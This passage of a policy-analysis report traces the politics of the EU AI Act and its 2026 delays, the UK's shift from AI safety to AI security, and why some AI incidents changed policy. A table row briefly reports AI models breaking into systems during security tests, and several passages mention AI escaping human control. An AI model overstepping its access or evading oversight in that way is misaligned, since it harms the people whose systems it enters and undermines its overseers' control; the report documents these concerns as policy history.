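The evidence that Mistral changed France's position is fairly good. France promoted rules on general-purpose AI a year before Mistral was founded in April 2023, but opposed binding ones seven months after the founding. Cédric O, who was digital minister when France made its 2022 proposal, had since become a Mistral adviser and shareholder. The claim therefore passes a test it would have to pass if it were true, but this doesn't prove it. The French government also wanted a national champion for its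 own reasons, and might have reached the same view without any lobbying.

The three governments gave way partly because they could not block the law alone. They represented about 47% of the EU's population, a large enough share to block it, but they also needed a fourth government. The Parliament was due for election in June 2024, so a failed deal could have left the EU without a law for a long time. The compromise also left the hardest question, what a developer must do about systemic risk, to a code of practice that the companies would help to write.

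### What rights groups won and lost on biometrics

The 2021 proposal banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for missing children, imminent threats and 32 kinds of crime. European Digital Rights and allied groups wanted the exceptions removed and the ban extended. In June 2023 the Parliament gave them most of what they had asked for. Interior ministries, working through the Council, then reversed many of these changes.

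| Practice | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | Complete ban | Ban, with police exceptions for certain victims, threats and 16 kinds of crime |
| Facial recognition on recorded footage | Ban, except for serious crime with a judge's approval | High-risk use, with approval required for searches for particular suspects |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and schools | Ban in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
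| Predicting who will commit a crime | Ban | Ban if the prediction relies only on profiling or personality |
| Mass collection of faces from the internet or CCTV | Ban | Ban |

Police forces normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority before using live facial recognition, and their country must first have passed a law allowing it. Governments also obtained a wider exemption than the one for military systems in the 2021 proposal. The final Act excludes any system used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates it.

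Governments pointed out that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and that a facial recognition network can find an abducted child in minutes. Rights groups replied that the same network has to scan everyone else's face too, and that a government could avoid the Act by calling a policing tool a matter of national security.

The civil-rights coalition still won several bans that the Commission had not proposed, including bans on the mass collection of facial images, emotion recognition at work and predicting crime from personality. The coalition was most successful where a ban mainly affected companies. The ban on collecting facial images threatens businesses such as Clearview AI, which had little support in the Council. A ban on live facial recognition, by contrast, would have restricted the governments whose ministers were voting on it.

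### Evidence on who shaped the 2024 Act

The 2020 consultation is the best record of what groups wanted. Political scientists analysed 505 submissions from businesses, campaign groups, research institutes and other non-state actors based in the EU. Every type of group expressed concern about AI and supported EU rules with some mandatory requirements. Businesses were less worried and wanted looser rules than other groups, and the gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

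These results describe preferences and can't show who had influence. They do show that many businesses had already accepted by 2021 that there would be a law and were arguing about how strict it should be. The EU therefore didn't force binding rules on an industry that opposed them all, and businesses lost less in 2021 than they would have if it had. The difference between countries also helps to explain why France and Germany led the resistance in 2023, along with the start-ups they most wanted to protect.

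Lake (2026) applied the advocacy coalition framework to the same consultation in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. Lake examined whether some kinds of belief were more likely than others to reach the final Act, and cites research by Tallberg and colleagues for the view that influence in the EU depends on shared beliefs as well as resources.

Lake analysed the 326 usable papers from a set of 440 position papers. A computer program searched them for phrases linked to themes such as fundamental rights, innovation or oversight, and measured how much weight each paper put on each theme. Lake then used a standard clustering method to sort the papers into six groups with similar weightings. The largest group focused on technical aspects of regulation, such as standards and certification, and included papers from companies, universities, campaign groups and public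 bodies. The others emphasised rights, innovation, the burden on industry, medical safety, or a mixture of themes. NGOs wrote about 44% of the papers in the rights group, and companies and business associations wrote about 70% of those in the industry group.

Lake then compared each group's profile with those of the 2020 White Paper and the 2024 Act, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the mix of themes in two texts matches. The Act was less similar to every group's profile than the White Paper had been. Similarity fell least for the technical group and most for the industry and innovation groups, with the rights group in between. Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering", in which demands that already look like rules survive better than broad hopes for innovation or justice, because a law has to state who must do what and who will check it.

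The explanation is plausible, but the method can't establish it. The profiles record which themes a paper stresses, not which side it takes. If a company and a campaign group each devote half their paper to oversight and half to innovation, the two papers have a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible score, even if the company wants less oversight and the group wants more. Any law will also contain more about enforcement than a White Paper does, whoever lobbied for it. On average the program coded only about 9% of a paper's sentences, and it may have missed the careful legal wording that business associations prefer.

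Lake is open about most of these limits and makes no causal claim about influence. Lake does state that the pattern was already visible in the Commission's proposal, but analysed only the White Paper and the final Act. The thesis is most useful as an overview of the arguments in 2020. It gives some support to the coalition framework, because different types of organisation shared beliefs, but like the American studies it doesn't show that the members of a group coordinated.

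Lobbying records show a clearer imbalance, though only in access. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. By then, however, the Parliament and the Council controlled the text, and the Act still gained duties that most of the groups at those meetings disliked. Documents that *Time* magazine obtained from the Commission show that OpenAI told officials in September 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The final Act doesn't classify general-purpose models as high-risk, as OpenAI wanted, but it does impose duties on the company under a new category.

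### From Draghi to the Digital Omnibus

In September 2024, two months after the EU published the Act, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. In it, he blamed complex regulation, among other things, for Europe's weakness in technology. A year later he called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules. Concerns about competition had helped to produce the Act, but they were now a reason to delay parts of it.

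In February 2025 the Commission dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. It adopted the decision on the day Vice President Vance criticised European regulation in Paris, so his speech can't have been the cause. That May, Csernatoni (2025) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that the EU was already shifting towards deregulation, and warned that this could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting norms.

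Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models with comments from around 1,000 participants. The US government objected to it in writing in spring 2025. The Commission published the code on 10 July, more than two months late, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter lists four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Rights groups complained that discrimination was not on that list.

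OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The safety coalition had thus gotten developers to tell a regulator that they would check for loss of control, the coalition's central fear.

Mistral was pressing for delay at the same time. On 3 July its chief executive and more than 40 other European business leaders, including the heads of Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the duties on high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The next day a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause. But on 19 November the Commission proposed pausing the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws.

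Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the standards they needed, or at the latest in December 2027 and August 2028. The Parliament and the Council made those deadlines the fixed start dates. They hoped to finish in late April 2026, but a dispute over the list of products under EU safety law delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They agreed in May, and the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules had been due to apply.

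### What the EU delayed

| Duty | Original date | Date since the 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
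| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, under the EU's machinery law |

The delay covers the main protections against the harms that concern the civil-rights coalition. Companies that sell hiring software, for instance, do not yet have to check their training data for bias, keep records or make human oversight possible. The rule that police need approval to search recorded footage for a particular suspect is in the same chapter of the Act, so its start has also moved to December 2027. Rights groups had obtained that rule in place of the ban they lost.

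The 16-month delay will exempt some systems for much longer than 16 months, possibly for good, because the high-risk rules don't apply to a type of system that is already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals to the 2026 regulation, a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling that model. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

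The regulation also changed the content of the law:

- It narrowed the idea of a safety component. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer makes a product high-risk.
- It moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law.
- It let the Commission switch off particular duties for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.
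- It weakened the duty on companies to train staff, which now requires them only to take measures that support AI literacy.
- It gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group, with power to inspect offices and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

The first four changes loosen the law, and the last tightens its enforcement against the largest developers. Raposo's view that the EU only bought time doesn't hold for machinery or for the systems that will now reach the market before the deadline.

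### Missing standards or industry pressure?

The EU's official reason for the delay is that companies lacked the means to comply. Without official technical standards, a company has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means and hope the regulator agrees. The regulation also cites member states' delays in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development. A company trying to comply in August 2026 would have had no official standard to follow, so even a strong supporter of the Act could reasonably prefer a delay to a year in which companies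 had to guess how to comply.

But the missing standards explain only part of what happened. When the Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025, it already knew that the standards bodies had missed their first deadline. Between then and November they missed a second, but business leaders, Draghi and several governments were also demanding a pause. Missing standards also don't explain why the EU weakened the training duty, which needs no standard, or took machinery out of the main rules. The missing standards and the demands for a pause are not fully independent explanations, because companies supply many of the experts who write the standards.

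The title of the Commission's proposal, as given in the European Parliament's resolution, lists amendments to the AI Act and an aviation law. The final title adds the machinery law, which suggests that this change came from the Parliament or the Council, where manufacturers can rely on national governments, rather than from the Commission. The change is also a case of subsystem shopping, since it moves factory AI from a law about AI and rights to one about machine safety.

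Business leaders had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for high-risk uses, 12 months for products and none for general-purpose models. Campaigners also gained from the negotiations, which added the ban on generating sexual images to the Commission's proposal. Companies that decide their system isn't high-risk must still register it, a duty the Commission had wanted to abolish.

American pressure explains the delay poorly. The US government and several American developers had complained most about the rules for general-purpose models, but the EU left those rules alone and strengthened the AI Office. The high-risk rules, which it did delay, would have cost European manufacturers, banks and employers at least as much as American companies. US pressure may have made European leaders more nervous about regulation in general, but the final text matches what European industry wanted more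 closely than what American technology companies wanted.

Missing standards best explain why a delay could attract such wide support, and industry's influence best explains the cuts unrelated to standards. The pattern also resembles the one in the American states. The duties that stayed on schedule mostly require documentation from a few rich developers, while the postponed ones require many companies to prevent harm, as Colorado's law did.

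### Did the core of the Act survive?

The coalition framework predicts that the Act's core will survive while the coalition that created it holds power. The 2021 proposal is the best guide to that core. It contained binding rules that get stricter as risk increases, bans on the worst uses, and duties that companies must meet before selling high-risk systems. All three are still law. The European Parliament also said in its press release of 16 June 2026 that the amendments keep the main provisions and the risk-based approach. Parliament had an interest in saying so, but the text supports the claim.

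The governing coalition changed less than the politics around it. In July 2024, most of the centre-right, the Social Democrats, the liberals and the Greens in the new Parliament backed von der Leyen for a second term. Judged by who held the deciding offices, the coalition behind the Act was still in power when it amended the law.

The 2024 elections strengthened the European Parliament's right wing. The centre-right European People's Party won 188 of the 720 seats, and the three groups to its right won 187. Together they have 375, a majority, so the party no longer has to compromise with the left on every vote. In November 2025 it used such a majority to weaken rules on companies' environmental reporting. Because it could do so again, the Social Democrats and liberals had a reason to accept a delay in the AI Act that they might otherwise have resisted.

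The prediction therefore holds, but this is weak evidence for the framework, because EU laws are hard to repeal under any theory. The Commission must propose the change, and both the Parliament and the Council must agree. Better evidence is that leaders conceded secondary matters (dates, definitions and paperwork) but kept the principle that companies must meet binding duties.

That principle does not yet apply in practice to most high-risk systems. Colorado also postponed its law before replacing it. If the remaining standards are still missing in late 2027, European companies will be able to repeat the argument for delay that they made in 2025 and that the Commission accepted.

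## How did the UK turn from light-touch regulation to AI safety, and then to AI security?

A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can change AI policy much faster than the EU's three institutions can. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government first left AI to existing regulators, then about seven months later hosted the first international summit on the dangers of the most capable models. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for those models. It then kept delaying the bill, and in February 2025 it renamed Sunak's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By early December 2026 the UK still had no law on the most capable models.

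### The first turn, month by month

According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, advances at companies such as London's DeepMind began around 2012 to raise concerns in the UK about catastrophic risk, but the regulatory debate at the time was mostly about bias and discrimination. By 2022 the government had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy of governing the uses of AI through existing regulators.

The March 2023 white paper set out this strategy in detail. Regulators for fields such as data protection and competition would apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. There would be no new regulator and, at first, no new legal duties.

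| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 29 March | The government publishes the white paper |
| 24 April | The taskforce receives £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
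| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Sunak appoints Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

Ministers had announced the taskforce before either letter appeared, so neither letter can have caused it. The taskforce originally had a commercial purpose, helping Britain build and adopt foundation models, as well as a safety one. The extinction statement can't have introduced Downing Street to the idea of existential risk, because the government's account of the 24 May meeting already mentioned "existential threats". The letters could still have helped to change the taskforce's purpose, which was almost entirely safety by the summer.

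### Who had the prime minister's ear?

The three chief executives who met Sunak in May signed the extinction statement six days later. In June he announced that their companies would give the UK early or priority access to models for safety research. The promise was voluntary, and it has been the basis of the British testing body's work since.

The advisers came mostly from technology and investment. Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, had urged governments in an April essay to slow the race to "God-like AI" and move the most dangerous research into a secure international facility. Matt Clifford, who co-founded a start-up investment company, and the diplomat Jonathan Black led the preparations for the summit. Henry de Zoete, a former Conservative adviser and entrepreneur, advised Sunak on AI. Outside government, Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a national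 laboratory called Sentinel to test frontier models.

The government adopted the part of these ideas that demanded the least of companies. It built a team of experts who could test models but left out any power to slow development. In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

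### Bletchley and its critics

At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Several leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release, and Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, credits the UK with creating a new kind of public body, which seven other countries had copied within two years. The UK also proposed an international scientific report on AI safety, which 100 experts then wrote under Yoshua Bengio.

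Two days before the summit, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to Sunak calling the summit a missed opportunity. The signatories, including the Trades Union Congress, said the workers and communities most affected by AI had been pushed to the margins while a few large companies shaped the agenda. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* compares the summit with the G7 and OECD initiatives on generative AI from the same period and finds all of them narrow and technocratic.

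In their introduction to the summit, the organisers justified the short agenda by arguing that bias, misinformation and job losses were serious, but that existing international processes and domestic policy could deal with them better. The short agenda probably also made it easier for China and the United States to sign the same declaration, which still mentioned fairness, bias and privacy.

Those reasons do not really explain the guest list. Unions could also have discussed frontier models, since those models might replace their members. The organisers pointed to domestic policy, but Britain's was weak and consisted mainly of the white paper's non-binding principles.

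### Did a sense of crisis change the policy?

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) argues that British policymakers changed their approach after the release of high-profile generative models in late 2022 and early 2023, in response to a perceived crisis and to a frame in which AI threatened humanity's public interest. Cheung calls the ability to promote such frames "digital agenda-setting power", and treats it as a distinct kind of power that can reduce or worsen the effects of technology. The study uses approaches from policy analysis that emphasise ideas.

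The government's own account of the May meeting shows that the frame reached it. The frame also helps explain why the summit was about catastrophe and not hiring software. But the government published the white paper four months after ChatGPT's release and a week after the pause letter, so neither the technology nor public alarm immediately changed policy by itself. The frame's influence is hard to separate from that of the people who promoted it, because the executives and advisers with access to Sunak were among its best-known supporters. A draft or memo from April or May 2023 that gave officials' reasons would help distinguish the two.

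Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes a more gradual change. Boris Johnson's government had already made "governing AI effectively" a pillar of its national strategy, while still relying on existing frameworks. Sunak's government then accepted that AI needed a more tailored approach. The white paper stayed in force after Bletchley, which fits this account. Sunak added a policy on AI models to the existing policy on AI uses, and neither was binding.

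Cheung is also a critic of the frame the study examines. In *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) argued that fears of extinction should not distract regulators from what generative AI is doing to journalism, creative work and public debate. The groups who wrote to Sunak had a similar concern.

### Labour's missing bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the Commons that July. The King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, mentioned requirements for the developers of the most powerful models but named no AI bill. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* noted that the government had given priority to bills on cybersecurity and digital information.

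Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told executives at Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies that the bill would be narrow. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that it would also have made the institute an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. According to Computing's *IT Essentials*, ministers had meant to introduce the bill in autumn 2024, and it would mainly have required developers to share their frontier models with the institute. They delayed it twice, the second time until summer 2025. In June 2025 the Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* reported a further delay to prepare a larger bill covering copyright as well as safety.

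Labour's allies had also urged caution. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* advised the government to give existing regulators more money and publish a plan for other gaps in the law, and argued that it could justify a bill on frontier models only after doing both. These conditions are sensible, but they gave ministers more to do before introducing a bill.

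### From Safety to Security

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the UK and the United States refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 countries supported. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* quotes the British government's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity". The government also said the statement did not deal properly with national security.

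Three days after the summit ended, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that its work would not change.

Rachovitsa disagrees, and describes the renaming as part of a turn towards the US government's priorities. The institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and dropped references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. Rachovitsa concludes that the institute now deals only with security, meaning protection from malicious actors and outside threats.

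The institute still studies loss of control, which need not involve any malicious actor, so that conclusion goes too far. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the institute's directors, wrote about AI systems that build better AI systems in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In the passages that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, they warn that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to "oversee and control them". The institute's agenda therefore kept the safety coalition's central concern but lost most of the civil-rights coalition's concerns. The same thing happened in the United States, whose institute dropped "safety" from its name four months after the British one.

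British law still gives the civil-rights coalition some protection elsewhere. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a UK parliamentary committee that organisations remain accountable for discriminatory results when they use AI, and that public bodies are also legally required to consider equality. But the institute's expertise would have made it easier to prove that a model was biased.

### The position in December 2026

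Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and soon took a stronger interest in AI risk. On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants international agreement:

- People can direct AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
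- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it away from bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. The government has also created a cabinet committee on AI, and its latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

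None of this obliges a developer to do anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs from three parties, found ten gaps in the British framework. The government cannot demand access to a model, require developers to report incidents or stop a release. The committee praised the institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee's suggestions included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

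The UK's nearest thing to a law on frontier AI is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of November. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that ministers would consider using the bill to protect essential services from AI that escapes human control, and to require reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The government tabled the amendment a week later. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier. Officials could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose penalties, wherever it was based.

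Smith opposes the clause and may be describing its widest possible effect. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause more modestly, as a way to understand AI cyber incidents and stop them from recurring, with the details left to consultation and secondary legislation. Either way, the clause is a good example of subsystem shopping, because the government has attached AI risk to a bill about hospitals and power stations, which is easier to pass than one about technology companies.

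On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a separate frontier AI law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty, because developers might then withhold their best models from Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of MPs, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in the country.

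Reynolds's fear has some basis. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But the UK had no frontier law when this happened, and the EU, which has one, does only moderately worse. A country can also lose access for reasons it does not control, as when the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026.

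### Why did the bill disappear?

Ministers, journalists and critics have linked the missing bill to Washington, economic growth and copyright. These explanations don't all fit every delay.

| Decision | Alignment with Washington | Priority of growth | Copyright dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024: no AI bill in the King's Speech | Unlikely, since Biden was president and wanted safety testing | Possible | Unlikely, since the main dispute had not begun |
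| February 2025: bill put off until summer | Possible | Possible | Possible, since the government was consulting on new rules |
| June 2025: bill put off for a larger one | Possible | Possible | Likely, since the larger bill was to cover copyright |
| December 2026: separate law rejected | Likely in one form, since ministers fear losing American models | Possible | Secondary |

Growth is the only explanation that could apply to every delay, but it is also the vaguest. Labour promised both growth and binding AI rules in its manifesto, so prioritising growth did not by itself rule out a bill. It probably made ministers receptive to companies' objections. In January 2025 Starmer's government accepted a plan for AI-led growth written by Clifford, who had helped organise Sunak's safety summit. The plan still recommended expanding the institute, which suggests that the choice of adviser does little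 to determine policy.

The case for Washington's influence rests mainly on timing. The refusal in Paris, the new name and the news of the delay all came within a few weeks of Trump's inauguration. Labour sources also told journalists in February 2025 that ministers were waiting partly to stay close to the Trump administration. Vice President Vance's Paris speech is unlikely to have caused the renaming three days later, since a new name and remit would normally take longer to prepare, but Trump's election in November left enough time. By 2026, dependence on American companies seems to have mattered more than agreement with the American government, since Reynolds still opposed a law even though Trump had returned to reviewing models.

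The copyright dispute mattered most in 2025. The government had proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and musicians, writers and members of the House of Lords fought this for months. Combining copyright with safety gave the bill a second set of opponents and slowed its drafting. The delay may also have suited ministers who already wanted more time.

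At Labour's party conference in September 2026, Narayan instead used copyright to argue against a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports the minister's claim that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so there was no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thinks Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed work can lead to a lawsuit by its owners, but it is unlikely to be a crime. The law is also little help against models trained abroad. The photo agency Getty Images dropped the training claim from its case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

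The influence of policy entrepreneurs in 2023 explains the turn to AI safety better than the turn to AI security. They had a proposal that a prime minister could carry out at once, with money and a few appointments. But a bill needed someone to push it through departments for a year or more, and no minister did.

### Why the institute lasted

The institute has outlasted two prime ministers' terms and its parent department, whose abolition Computer Weekly reported when Burnham took office. It placed little burden on companies, because they could choose whether to cooperate, and it gave them free tests by respected experts. The same companies would have had a reason to organise against a bill.

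The coalitions also wanted the institute for different reasons. The safety coalition wanted someone outside the companies to test models for catastrophic abilities, while security officials wanted early warning of new weapons and hacking methods. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment added the economic argument that privileged access to models helps growth and that an AI assurance industry with more than 12,500 workers has grown up around the institute. The new name made it easier for a government that cared most about security and growth to defend a body its opponents had created. In November, Burnham called the institute a "global asset" and credited Sunak for it.

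But the institute's success has made a law harder to pass. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. If that is right, the voluntary arrangement that the safety coalition won in 2023 now gives officials a reason to oppose the binding law it wants. This is true even if the companies never threaten to withdraw, as long as officials think they might.

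### Does centralised government make reversal easier?

Chatham House lists the concentration and legitimacy of authority among the factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance, along with how people frame the crisis, existing coordination channels and the main actors' incentives. Authority in Britain was highly concentrated in 2023. Sunak could fund a taskforce, change its purpose and call a summit without new legislation, and Kyle could later change the institute's name and remit just as easily.

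The same concentration makes the lack of a law harder to excuse than in the United States. Unlike either party in Congress, Labour had enough votes to pass a bill alone. The House of Lords can delay a government, as it did over copyright, but it rarely stops a measure that was in the manifesto. The public is not an obstacle either. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reports a YouGov poll in which nearly four in five people supported an AI regulator, though people who tell pollsters this may not vote on it. Labour's failure to introduce the bill is therefore stronger evidence of what its ministers wanted than Congress's failure to legislate is of what most of its members wanted.

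Centralisation also gives groups that lose a policy argument fewer other governments to lobby. American safety groups could take their proposals to California and New York, but British groups had to keep trying to persuade the same government, mainly through committees of MPs and amendments to other bills.

Ministers have cited their ability to act quickly as a reason to wait. MLex reports that about two years after Bletchley, Narayan said the institute needed no statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong. In early 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making sexualised images of real people, the government did act within weeks, but largely by bringing into force an offence that Parliament had already created. Ministers have no equivalent power to stop the release of a dangerous frontier model.

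## Why do some AI incidents change policy and others not?

The number of people harmed is a poor guide to whether an AI incident will change policy. Grok's sexualised images killed nobody, but British ministers responded within weeks. In February 2026 an American strike killed at least 168 people at a school in Iran, and early reports partly blamed AI, but by mid-October Congress had not passed a law in response. Incidents have changed policy most where organised groups were already demanding a change and governments could make it by restricting companies rather than themselves.

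### Six events compared

The last column lists measures that followed each event, whether or not the event caused them. The break-ins and the strike happened less than a year ago, so their entries may change.

| Event | How visible was the harm? | Who was ready to use it? | Was a proposal waiting? | What did governments adopt within about a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | No clear harm, but millions of people tried it | Safety and civil-rights coalitions | Yes in the EU, partly in the US and UK | US: Biden's order. UK: summit and AI Safety Institute. EU: deal on duties for general-purpose models |
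| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | A sudden fall in share prices | Industry and national-security coalitions | Yes, on both sides | US: a plan for lighter rules at home, and a chip restriction that lasted three months. Italy: a block on the app |
| Deaths of young chatbot users, public from October 2024 | High, with named children and parents who spoke out | Child-safety groups | Partly | US: companion-chatbot laws in New York and California. EU: a non-binding resolution |
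| Grok's sexualised images, around New Year 2026 | High, with identifiable victims on a public platform | Women's and children's groups | Yes | UK: a new offence brought into force. EU: a ban on such tools. US: a Senate vote to let victims sue |
| Break-ins by AI models during security tests, disclosed in summer 2026 | Low, and known mainly from companies' own reports | Safety coalition, security officials | Yes | US: a voluntary accord. UK: an amendment to a cyber bill. EU: no new rule, since a reporting duty already existed |
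| Strike on the school in Minab, February 2026 | Very high, but AI's role is disputed | Peace and arms-control groups, several senators | Yes | US: rules in a Senate committee's defence bill, not yet law in mid-October |

ChatGPT's release fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, because it harmed nobody in particular. It fits Kingdon's older, looser idea better. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) notes that Kingdon also counted powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experience. ChatGPT let legislators who had read about AI for years try it themselves.

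ChatGPT may explain why all of these governments acted in 2023, but their responses differed because each used the powers and plans it already had. The EU was already writing a law and added duties on general-purpose models to it. The White House drew on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Sunak had no bill, but he could call a summit and fund a team of testers. Italy's data protection authority moved fastest, blocking ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 under privacy law that predated the chatbot.

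### DeepSeek and its two lessons

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 was about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's best public model, and DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's underlying model cost under $6 million in computing. That figure left out research and hardware, but it alarmed investors. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

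David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that day that DeepSeek showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. Trump had revoked the order a week before the panic, so DeepSeek can't have been the reason. But it gave the industry coalition a better argument for its next demand, federal preemption of state laws. OpenAI asked for preemption in its March comment to the White House, citing the model as a sign that America's lead was narrowing.

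Supporters of export controls used the same model to argue for more government action. That January, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that chip controls now mattered even more. DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to stay just inside the 2022 export limits. The United States barred them a year later. Supporters of controls concluded that a loophole had helped China. Critics replied that Chinese engineers had learned to do more with less because chips were scarce. Settling the dispute would require knowing what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips, which nobody can observe.

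Both sides gained something. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The AI Action Plan, published in July, attacked regulation at home and called for stricter enforcement of chip controls abroad. An event can strengthen opposing sides when their demands burden different people. Most American developers could accept both parts of the plan, but Nvidia could not. It lobbied against the H20 rule, and in July the department agreed to let sales resume.

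Italy's data protection authority was again the first in Europe to respond formally, blocking DeepSeek's app within days over its handling of personal data, but the UK did not block it.

### Children and chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. The lawsuits brought specific families and products to public attention, and child-safety groups already had years of experience with social media laws.

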